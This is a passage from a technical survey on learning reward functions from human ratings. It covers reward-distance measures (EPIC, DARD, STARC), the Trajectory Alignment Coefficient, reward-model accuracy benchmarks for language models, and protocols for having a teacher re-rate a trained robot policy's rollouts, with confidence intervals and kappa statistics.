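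Stopping early works if the policy gets better before it gets worse. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, wrong-drawer failures grew along with the success rate at every distance they measured, so no budget would have given the improvement without the harm. Changing the reward did work. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and used Robometer to score them. An attempt that had only opened the wrong drawer then looked like one that had done nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator and someone who knows which kind of mistake to remove.

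Limiting how far the policy can depart from its starting point also requires a starting policy worth staying close to. Language models have one, and so did Luo and colleagues' robot. In the benchmarks for rating-based learning, the policy usually starts out random, and staying close to that would keep the robot on the floor. The limit doesn't settle the spacing either. It slows the car's move towards fast driving, but the learned reward still determines the direction.

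### Asking about risk

To determine the spacing, the teacher has to judge more than one rollout at a time. For example, the teacher could compare ten slow drives with a set of seven good drives and three crashes. If the teacher prefers the slow drives, and judges a set by its average return, then $v$ must be above 7. The next comparison could use a set with eight or nine good drives out of ten. Each answer narrows the range of possible values for $v$, and if each one halves the range, four answers would reduce it from 10 to about 0.6. People may not weigh risks so consistently, but even a rough answer would provide information about the reward that no rating of a single drive contains.

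## Do scores of the learned reward predict how the policy will behave?

Answers about risk can improve a reward, but someone still has to decide whether the reward is good enough to train a policy on for a million steps. Researchers have proposed scores that assess a reward without training a policy. Some measure the distance between the learned reward and a true one. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) instead measures how well the reward's ordering of trajectories agrees with a person's. Language-model developers use a score similar to TAC, so their field also provides evidence about how far such scores can be trusted.

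### Distances between two rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number doesn't work, because rewards that look very different can have the same effect. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Suppose $\Phi$ is higher when a plate is closer to the sink. The table robot then gains a bonus for carrying the plate towards the sink and loses it again on the way back. Over an endless trajectory the bonuses cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains an advantage over another.

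Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It first adjusts each reward by its averages over random states and actions, which cancels any shaping and any constant. It then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions and converts it to a distance:

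$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies under rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the expected return under $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_B)\le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

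The constant $K$ is at least 1, and it grows if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the collection.

This limit is loose. If the true reward is always +1 or −1, the regret can't exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$ even without the theorem. With $K=1$, the theorem improves on that maximum only if the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.97.

In experiments, the distance was more informative than the theorem. Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distance between several rewards and the true one, first on a mixture of random and expert trajectories and then on expert trajectories alone. They also trained new policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

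| Reward | Distance, mixture | Distance, expert only | Return of new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.026 | 0.034 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.057 | 0.100 | −5.6 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states only | 0.404 | 0.520 | −27.3 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states and actions | 0.894 | 0.930 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.397 | 0.00005 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. An expert never goes there, so Mirage matches the true reward on expert trajectories. This is the same problem as the walking robot's unrated lunge, and the distance detects it only if the collection includes such transitions.

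The method that fitted the two rewards to demonstrations trained a policy alongside each one. Those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. So with online ratings too, a score for the final reward predicts what a new policy would learn from it, which may differ from what the policy trained alongside it has learned.

EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a plate jumping from the table to the ceiling. A learned reward was never fitted to these, so its output there is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD to address this. Like EPIC, DARD removes shaping, but it uses knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state to keep the averages closer to realistic transitions. The paper does not prove any limit on regret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and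 colleagues, 2023) shows that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, so two rewards that agree on every possible transition may have a distance above zero.

Their own family of distances, STARC, also ignores differences between rewards that average out over the possible next states. Suppose lifting a plate works half the time. One reward gives 1 for every attempt, and another gives 2 for a success and 0 for a failure. Both average 1 per attempt, so every policy has the same expected return under both. STARC replaces each reward with its average over the possible next states, removes the shaping, and divides by the size of what is left. The distance between the results is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

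Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger limit on regret. Take any two policies such that $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under the learned reward $R_2$. Writing $J_1$ for expected return under the true reward $R_1$, we have

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1-\min_\pi J_1\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the two rewards. Unlike EPIC's theorem, this covers policies that are not optimal, and it measures the loss against the full range of returns available. There is a matching lower limit too: if the distance is large, some pair of policies has a large regret.

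The researchers tested how well the distance between two rewards predicts regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Even STARC left about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained, although the researchers knew both rewards exactly and could compute the best policies. In Reacher, they had to estimate STARC from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, though the real distance is zero. For a reversed reward, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the test rewards sensibly, but the 0.90 alone would not show that the true reward and its shaped copy were equivalent.

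Distances like these can detect spacing errors that rating data don't rule out. If a car's crashes, slow drives and good drives have returns of 0, 9 and 10, a reward that gives them 0, 1 and 10 ranks them correctly. But if the three outcomes are equally common, the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns is 0.42.

However, all three distances require a true reward to compare with. A simulated teacher has one, but a person who sorts clips into "bad", "neutral" and "good" doesn't, at least not in a form that a program can use. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most $\epsilon$ more than its distance from the stand-in. But nobody could work out $\epsilon$ from ratings alone, because even a huge number of them wouldn't determine the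 spacing.

### Scoring a reward by its ordering

TAC needs only a person's judgments, which makes it the natural candidate for rating-based learning. Muslimani and colleagues introduced it in 2025. The program takes every pair of trajectories that the person has compared and checks which one has the higher return under the reward. The score is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

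Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement.

Rescaling the reward doesn't affect TAC, and neither does shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Short segments cut from the middle of longer trajectories usually start in different states, so shaping can change the TAC computed on them even though the best policy stays the same.

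Ratings cause a further complication, because they contain many ties. Suppose a teacher puts four trajectories in classes 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the reward orders the classes perfectly. The four pairs from different classes all agree, so $P=4$ and $Q=0$. The two pairs within a class are ties for the teacher, but a neural network almost never gives two trajectories exactly the same return, so $Y_0=2$ and $X_0=0$. The score is

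$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4\times 6}}=\frac{4}{\sqrt{24}}\approx 0.82$$

although the reward has made no mistake that the ratings could reveal.

The highest TAC a reward without ties can reach is the square root of the share of pairs whose two ratings fall in different classes. With 100 ratings spread evenly over four classes, that is 0.87. If 90 of the ratings are "bad" and 10 are "good", it is only 0.43. A TAC of 0.43 could therefore come from a perfect reward for one teacher and a poor reward for another.

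The simplest remedy is to leave out the pairs that the teacher tied, which the definition allows because it doesn't require every pair to be compared. The score then becomes $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, and a reward that fits every rating scores 1. Muslimani and colleagues probably did this in 2026, when they converted the human ratings from the R4 study into preferences. The 159 Reacher clips make 12,561 possible pairs and the 115 Hopper clips make 6,555, but the researchers averaged 9,900 and 5,700 preferences per person. The missing pairs are presumably mostly ties. If the researchers had kept all the pairs, a perfect reward would have scored only about 0.89 in Reacher and 0.93 in Hopper.

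Even with ties left out, TAC has another weakness: it counts every pair equally. Suppose the teacher has rated 100 attempts at walking, with 25 in each of four classes. In one attempt in the lowest class, the robot lunges onto its face, and the learned reward gives this attempt the highest return. Everything else is in the right order. The lunge is misordered with the 75 attempts in the higher classes, out of 3,750 pairs from different classes. TAC is therefore 0.96, but a policy trained on this reward may learn to lunge every time.

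Unlike plain rating data, TAC lets a person rank probability distributions over trajectories as well as single trajectories. In the example of the car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, the reward orders the three outcomes correctly and scores 1. Muslimani and colleagues add the policy that crashes 10% of the time, which the reward ranks above staying parked and most people would rank below it. One of the six pairs is now wrong, and the score falls to $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. So TAC can detect wrong spacing between rewards if the teacher ranks some of these distributions, but not if the program computes it from ratings of single clips.

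The choice of trajectories also matters. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied behaviour, and generated their trajectories with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, a 4 × 4 grid, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. But a dozen trajectories can cover most of what an agent might do in a grid that small, and a robot has far more possible behaviours.

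### Helping people choose and write rewards

The first test of TAC's practical value used the same small grid, called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent has to find food and water, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and should be hungry for as little time as possible. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose repeatedly between two reward functions. They counted how often the practitioners chose the one that trained better agents, averaging over three learning algorithms and many settings.

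When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When they also saw each reward's TAC, this rose to 93%, and adding a plot of the disagreements raised it to 95%. Average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

A participant who always picked the reward with the higher TAC would be right whenever that reward produced the better policy. The 93% therefore suggests that higher TAC went with better policies in nearly all of these pairs. But the "expert" ranking used to compute TAC came from the task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger. No person ranked the trajectories, so the study doesn't show how well TAC works when the ranking contains human inconsistency.

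The 2026 study used a harder task and real judgments. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all of them saw each clip's return under their current reward, and six also saw the reward's TAC.

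The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and ran 125 test landings. On average, the lander touched the pad in 63% of the landings when the participant had seen TAC and 20% when they hadn't (p = 0.042). Participants who had seen TAC also reported about 30% less workload.

The five participants without TAC had a mean success rate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, this is only possible if one person's reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. The difference between the groups therefore depends on very few people, and it would have been much smaller if one more of the five had succeeded.

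TAC gave participants no new information, since everyone could see both returns in every pair and could have counted the mistakes by hand. It summarized those mistakes in a single number that participants could try to raise, and raising it seems to have led to better landings. This is modest evidence that agreement on 15 well-chosen pairs can predict a policy's success in a task where the reward has only eight adjustable weights. A neural network could much more easily match all 15 pairs and still be wrong elsewhere.

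### Training a reward to score well

If a higher TAC leads to better policies, a program could maximise it directly. Gradient descent can't improve TAC because it is a count, so Muslimani and colleagues use Soft-TAC, the smooth version whose theorems resemble R4's. They compared it with the standard cross-entropy loss for preferences. The table gives averages with standard errors, and lower lap times are better.

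| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward | p, Soft-TAC against cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 ± 4.4 | −30.6 ± 5.9 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 ± 41 | 991 ± 56 | 2,540 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 ± 0.7 | 277.7 ± 0.3 | 276.0 | 0.003 |

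Soft-TAC has the better average in every comparison, but only the difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 is clearly larger than chance would explain. In the three tasks with human judgments, the policies perform far worse than those trained on the environment's own reward.

R4 learned from the same people's ratings and earned −27.7 in Reacher and 1,410 in Hopper. Soft-TAC did better in Reacher and worse in Hopper. The comparison is rough because R4 used 100 ratings per person while Soft-TAC drew its pairs from nearly all the clips, and the two papers measured the final policies differently. Still, optimizing TAC directly didn't produce consistently better policies than R4, which learns the order of the classes in a different way.

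In the racing task, Soft-TAC's benefit came from a different trade-off between parts of the reward. The program learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the others fixed. Soft-TAC raised this weight to 7.0, whereas cross-entropy settled at 0.5, below the default of 1.0. Changing that weight alone could not fit some of the training pairs, and under cross-entropy these pairs produced large gradients that cancelled the gradients from pairs the reward got right. Soft-TAC's gradient shrinks on pairs the reward gets badly wrong, so the weight kept growing. Because the other weights were fixed, the larger weight changed what the car would sacrifice for speed.

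In the same game, Muslimani and colleagues also tried to teach driving styles. They labelled races as more aggressive or more timid by indicators such as collisions, trips off the track and attempts to overtake, and then graded the trained drivers by the same indicators. This evaluation comes unusually close to judging a policy by its teacher's own standard. The aggressive Soft-TAC drivers collided and left the track far more often than the timid ones and attempted more overtaking. They also left the track more often than aggressive drivers trained by cross-entropy, but did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish higher.

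### When the better score goes with the worse policy

Kharyal and colleagues ran a test closer to this section's question. In an appendix, they report the TAC of the rewards from R4 and its four competitors in three of the online tasks, with the environment reward as the reference. The last column repeats the final returns for cheetah-run.

| Method | TAC, walker-walk | TAC, humanoid-stand | TAC, cheetah-run | Return, cheetah-run |
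| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R4 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 748 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 502 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 496 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 464 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 111 |

On walker-walk, the five methods rank in the same order by TAC as by return. On humanoid-stand, R4 leads on both measures, and the others mostly fail to stand. On cheetah-run, RbRL has the lowest TAC and the lowest return, but among the other four methods, the higher the TAC, the lower the return. A researcher who chose the reward with the highest TAC would have picked PEBBLE and got a return of 464, while another method reached 748.

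Across the three tasks, there are 30 pairs of methods to compare on the same task. In 22 of them, the method with the higher TAC also has the higher return. That is better than guessing, but much of the agreement comes from TAC giving low scores to rewards that had failed altogether.

However, the cheetah-run scores may not be comparable, because Kharyal and colleagues scored each reward on trajectories from that method's own training. A policy that learns quickly and then keeps performing well produces many similar trajectories, which are hard to order. Suppose a reward orders everything correctly except the trajectories from the final plateau, which it orders at random. If the plateau makes up 63% of training, TAC is about 0.60. If it makes up 35%, TAC is about 0.88. Two equally good rewards could therefore get the scores that R4 and PEBBLE got because one policy reached its plateau earlier.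 R4 did learn faster than the others on cheetah-run, which fits this explanation, but only scoring all five rewards on one common set of trajectories would show whether it is correct.

Another possibility, suggested by the maze experiment, is that PEBBLE's reward became accurate late in training, after its policy had learned poor behavior from earlier versions of the reward. If so, a new policy trained on the finished reward might do better than 464.

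The policy's behaviour also depends on which pairs the reward ranks wrongly. Suppose ten rollouts are ranked from best to worst, which gives 45 pairs. One reward moves the worst rollout to the top and keeps the other nine in order, so it ranks nine pairs wrongly and has a TAC of 0.6. Another reward also ranks nine pairs wrongly, all among the five worst rollouts, and has the same TAC. If the policy can produce any of the ten rollouts, it will learn the worst behaviour from the first reward and the best from the second. R4's TAC of 0.60 on cheetah-run could come from either kind of mistake, but its high return suggests that its mistakes were mostly harmless.

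### Accuracy of reward models for language

Developers of language models usually grade a reward model by its accuracy (the share of pairs it orders correctly). Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so R4's TAC of 0.60 corresponds to 80% accuracy and PEBBLE's 0.88 to 94%. Evidence about accuracy is therefore also evidence about TAC, though it comes from work on language models, where the policy starts out competent.

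In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies against reward models of varying accuracy in a synthetic setting, where the correct labels were known. They found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, as we would expect from the ten rollouts. How well accuracy predicted policy performance also depended heavily on how the researchers measured accuracy.

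Part of the weakness may come from how similar the candidates are. Suppose a policy's quality depends on the reward's accuracy and on unrelated factors, each contributing the same amount of variation. The correlation between accuracy and quality is then 0.71. If all the candidates are good, so that their accuracies vary only a fifth as much, the correlation drops to 0.20. Accuracy can therefore help reject a hopeless reward model but be nearly useless for choosing among the best few. In R4's table, TAC likewise identified RbRL's failure on cheetah-run but not the best of the others.

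How well the scores predict the policy's behaviour also depends heavily on how the developer uses the reward. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark of reward-model accuracy, predict performance in best-of-$n$ sampling well. For reinforcement learning, the paper concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. It recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in one's own set-up instead of downloading the finished model.

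This difference makes sense because best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the rewards and draws its answers from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and it moves the policy away from the answers used to measure the reward's accuracy.

More recent results cast doubt on whether accuracy is even a prerequisite. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares how well several measures of accuracy predict the improvement from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was substantially less predictive than the alternatives, and its correlation with the improvement was negative. Trends were similar with different training prompts, with a different reward model as the ground truth, or with a GPT model judging how often the trained policy beat its starting version. In these experiments, higher accuracy on this benchmark was no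 reason to expect a better policy, though this doesn't mean that accuracy does harm in general.

One likely reason is that the benchmark's answers come from other models. Razin and colleagues define accuracy relative to a particular distribution of answer pairs, so a reward model has no single accuracy. During training it scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so accuracy measured on other answers can mislead. Measuring accuracy on the policy's outputs isn't enough either, since in their experiment the reward's variance predicted early gains far better.

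Some benchmark designers have tried to test their scores against trained policies from the start. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) scored reward models on 12 measures in 12 subject areas. They then trained language models on a range of reward models and had people on a large crowdsourcing platform compare the results, to see which measures had predicted which language models people would prefer. This is a better standard than environment return or a gold reward model, because people judge the final behaviour. But a score that predicts a crowd's average preference might not predict one teacher's ratings.

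*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow the preferences of individual users. Reward models' scores on it correlate significantly more strongly with the quality of the resulting policies than scores on other benchmarks do, both for best-of-$n$ sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO. The paper judges the policies by criteria tailored to each user, whereas earlier studies often used generic criteria. Some of the benchmark's advantage may come from this match between the test and the criteria, since a test of personal preferences should best predict how well a policy satisfies them. The match is a reason to use the benchmark for rating-based learning, where the goal is to satisfy the particular teacher who gave the ratings.

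The most direct approach is to keep measuring the reward on the policy's current outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for questions with known answers, checking all 25,600 answers that a small Qwen model gave during each training run. The reward is a judge model's probability that an answer is correct. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. The typical gap between probability and accuracy was 0.074 for the new reward and 0.141 for a standard reward built on the same model. The new reward also scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. Over 100 training steps, its average stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy wasn't exploiting it.

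Even this reward's improvements only partly carried over to the policy. For some groups of answers, both rewards gave almost no usable signal, so improving the reward on those groups couldn't change what the policy learned.

The check was easy because the researchers had access to the correct ratings. When the teacher is a person, checking a learned reward on the policy's current behaviour requires that person to rate new rollouts. Those ratings already measure how good the policy is, regardless of how the learned reward scores on the check.

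## How can a trained policy be tested directly against the rating classes?

Using the learned reward to sort the policy's rollouts into classes would save the teacher's time, but an error in the reward that misled the policy would also mislead the grading. Training selects the policy for a high predicted return, and under RbRL's formula for class probabilities, a higher predicted return always makes the top class more probable. For example, the robot whose walks of 1, 3 and 5 metres earned ratings of 0, 1 and 2 then learned to lunge 7 metres onto its face. If the learned reward equals the distance and $k=30$, the formula gives the 5-metre walk a 99.6% chance of belonging to the top class, and gives the lunge only about a one in twenty million chance of belonging to any other class.

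R4 has no boundaries, so we can't use it to assign a class to a new rollout. Suppose the table robot's "neutral" attempts have predicted returns between 2 and 3, and its "good" ones between 6 and 9. A rollout with a predicted return of 4.5 could belong to either class. We could put a boundary in the middle of the gap, but R4's training doesn't determine where the teacher would put it. A rollout with a predicted return of 12 would count as "good" wherever in the gap we put the boundary, whatever the robot did to earn that return.

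### The re-rating test

The alternative is to have the teacher rate the finished policy. A fair test could go like this:

1. The researchers write down what each class means, how many rollouts they will collect, and which criterion the policy has to meet.
2. They freeze the policy, run it from new starting states and keep every rollout.
3. They cut one clip from each rollout, by a rule chosen in advance. The clips are as long as the ones the teacher rated during training.
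4. They add clips that the teacher rated earlier, with equal numbers from each class, and shuffle everything together.
5. The teacher rates all the clips on the original scale, without knowing which are new, what ratings the old ones received or what return any of them earned.
6. The researchers report how many rollouts landed in each class. Separately, they compare the two ratings of each old clip.

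Most of this is already good practice in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a reference protocol in which researchers write the success criteria before the run, mix the policies blind within one session, report counts instead of percentages, and have someone other than the author of the criteria do the scoring. A re-rating test can't follow the last rule, because it measures the teacher's own standard, so the teacher has to score the clips. This makes it even more important to hide where each clip came from.

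To compare several policies, we can borrow a method from the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team set up one starting scene, ran every policy from it in random order, and then moved on to the next scene, so any change in lighting during the day affected all the policies about equally. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running.

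Hiding the return from teachers matters because their own judgment can differ from it. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot segments, with each segment's return shown on the screen to help with close calls. For one kind of pair, most of them preferred the segment with the lower return, since a segment can score well and still look clumsy. Teachers less confident than these volunteers might have chosen the other segment because they saw its higher return.

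### What fifty rollouts can establish

Suppose the teacher rates 50 rollouts of the table robot and calls 40 "good", 10 "neutral" and none "bad". The mean class is 1.8 and the top share is 80%. The lowest share is zero, so the robot has met a floor of "neutral" so far.

The 80% is only an estimate of how often the robot would earn "good" in the long run. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $m$ rollouts, its ends are

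$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\frac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{m}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 67% to 89%. If another robot earned "good" in 35 of its 50 rollouts, we couldn't say with any confidence which robot was better, since the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 9.

A robot that gets no "bad" ratings in 50 rollouts may still produce bad rollouts. If its true rate of "bad" rollouts is $q$, the chance of seeing none in 50 is $(1-q)^{50}$, which drops to 5% only when $q$ reaches 5.8%. The robot might therefore still break a glass in about one attempt out of seventeen. To lower this limit on $q$ from 5.8% to 1%, the teacher would have to rate about 300 rollouts and find no bad ones.

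Shorter tests establish even less. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. It uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious than a one-sided one. A robot that breaks nothing in 20 rollouts could therefore have a true breakage rate of nearly 17%.

These calculations assume that the rollouts are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated when they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. *LEAF* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for AI models that control robots, but its 120 test cases are three versions of each of 40 tasks, and the intervals ignore any similarity between versions.

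Cutting several clips from one rollout has a similar effect. Suppose researchers take five clips from each of ten rollouts, and "good" ratings have a correlation of 0.5 between clips from the same rollout. The 50 clips then carry about as much information as 17 independent ones.

The rollouts also come from a single trained policy, so they can't show how good a policy the same method would produce with a different random seed.

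The number of rollouts to collect is partly a matter of convention. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the TRI team used 50 per task and policy on real robots and 200 in simulation, without deriving either number. A sequential test can reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare two policies. *Physical AI* describes one that needs 10 to 50 trials, and up to 32% fewer than other tests with the same error rates. Its stopping rule controls the risk of a false result, whereas stopping as soon as the results look good would favour whichever policy happened to be ahead.

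The test takes little of the teacher's time if the clips are short. At the average rating speed in White and colleagues' user study, a teacher would rate 50 new clips and 60 old ones in about eight minutes.

### How consistent is the teacher?

The old clips show how much of the result is noise in the teacher's judgment. Suppose the researchers include 20 from each class, and the two sets of ratings compare like this:

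| Earlier rating | Now "bad" | Now "neutral" | Now "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "bad" | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| "neutral" | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| "good" | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The teacher gave the same rating to 44 of the 60 clips, or 73%. But if the teacher had shuffled the new ratings at random, a third would still have matched. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

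$$\kappa=\frac{0.733-0.333}{1-0.333}=0.6$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Plain kappa treats a change from "good" to "bad" as no worse than a change from "good" to "neutral". For ordered classes, weighted kappa is more suitable, because it counts each disagreement by the squared number of classes between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

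$O_{ij}$ is the number of clips that moved from class $i$ to class $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number we would expect if the two ratings were unrelated but the totals for each class stayed the same. In the table, 16 clips moved by one class and none by two, so the numerator is 16. The denominator is 80, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.8.

In the bottom row of the table, only 15 of the 20 clips first rated "good" were rated "good" again. If every rollout of the new policy were exactly as good as those clips, we would expect about 75% of them to be rated "good". So the policy's 80% doesn't show that it falls short of the best behaviour the teacher saw during training. The 75% is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 clips, and its interval runs from 53% to 89%.

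Taking equal numbers from each class makes these figures easier to interpret. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), an AI model scored more than 5,000 robot videos on a three-level scale. Its scores matched the human scores exactly 88% of the time and were within one level 99% of the time, yet the weighted kappa was only 0.73. High raw agreement is easy to reach when most videos belong to the same class. If 88% of the videos are "good", a rater who calls every video "good" will agree with the teacher 88% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

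### When the teacher's standards change

Kappa doesn't show whether a teacher has become stricter. Suppose the same number of ratings change, but all of them downwards, with eight "neutral" clips becoming "bad" and eight "good" clips becoming "neutral". Agreement is still 73%, and weighted kappa is still exactly 0.8. Only the totals differ, with 28 "bad" and 12 "good" clips out of 60 instead of 20 of each.

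This kind of change is likely if the policy has improved. MacGlashan and colleagues saw people score the same behaviour very differently depending on what they had just watched. Kharyal and colleagues also expect raters to adjust their standards over time, and link this to "response shift", a concept from research on fatigue and quality of life.

Re-rating the old clips allows a rough correction for a teacher who has become stricter. Suppose the teacher now rates 24 of the 50 new rollouts "good", and in the same session gives "good" to 12 of the 20 clips that used to be "good" and to none of the others. If the new rollouts resemble those 20 clips, about 24/0.6 = 40 of them would have been "good" by the earlier standard. If most of the new rollouts are much better than those clips, the correction is too large, because few of them would have lost a "good" rating under the stricter standard.

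Whether to correct for a change in the teacher's standard depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether training produced behavior the teacher would have rated highly at the time, we need the earlier standard. Someone deciding whether to use the robot at their own dinner table will care more about the teacher's current standard.

Tiredness can also change the ratings. White and colleagues suggest that attention span and fatigue may make ratings inconsistent, but leave measuring the effect to future work. Shuffling the clips at least spreads the teacher's tiredness evenly over old and new ones. If the teacher repeats their earlier ratings of old clips less often in the second half of the session than in the first, the session was probably too long.

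Another teacher's ratings can't replace the original teacher's. Kharyal and colleagues let participants set their own scales, and caution that comparing raw ratings between people may be inappropriate. Even with a shared scale, people often disagree. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two people scored robot videos generated by AI models, with written criteria and examples on the screen. They gave the same score to 54% of 8,093 items for physical realism and to 56% of 300 items for consistency between camera views.

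The teacher who trained a policy should therefore also rate its rollouts. To combine results from several teachers, we can use the chance that a random rollout gets a higher class than a random old clip in the same session, counting a tie as half. For the 50 rollouts and 60 clips in the table, this chance is 78%. It depends only on the order of the classes, so we can compute it for a teacher with four classes or one with twelve. Their results are roughly comparable if they rated the same old clips.

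### Failures outside the clip

A clip can be good even if the rollout ends badly. Kharyal and colleagues limited their Hopper clips to 200 steps, although an episode can last 1,000. If a policy hops well for 340 steps and then falls, the rollout contains 141 possible 200-step clips, and only one includes the last step. A teacher could rate 50 such clips "good" without seeing the fall.

Shorter clips have the same problem in longer tasks. If a walking robot stumbles in one of the twenty 50-step segments of every episode, and the teacher sees one random segment from each of 50 episodes, there is an 8% chance that the teacher never sees a stumble.

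The teacher should therefore also rate some complete rollouts. These ratings should be counted separately, because the teacher has never applied the scale to anything so long. Showing the teacher only the end of each rollout would save time but lose information. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an AI model to judge whether robots had completed their tasks. On robots and labs that were new to it, the model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with ten frames of video, but only 78% with the last frame alone.

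### Teachers who have rated the final behaviour

None of the rating-based studies included such a test, but some robotics studies in which people gave preferences have come close.

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person used two systems, one that learned a reward from five demonstrations and one that learned it from one demonstration and 15 preferences. The researchers trained a policy on each reward in simulation, then ran it three times on the physical robot in a scene different from the training one. The person who had taught the robot then rated on a seven-point scale how well it had accomplished the task and whether it "did what I wanted".

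When participants compared the two robots, significantly more thought the one taught with preferences had done better (p = 0.02). The robot taught only by demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the test scenes than it had been in training. A test in the original scene might have missed this, so it's worth varying the starting states in a re-rating test.

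The study still falls short of the full test. Three rollouts give little evidence about rare failures, and the participants gave one rating to all three together. They also rated how easy each system was to use, so they must have known which system had produced which behaviour.

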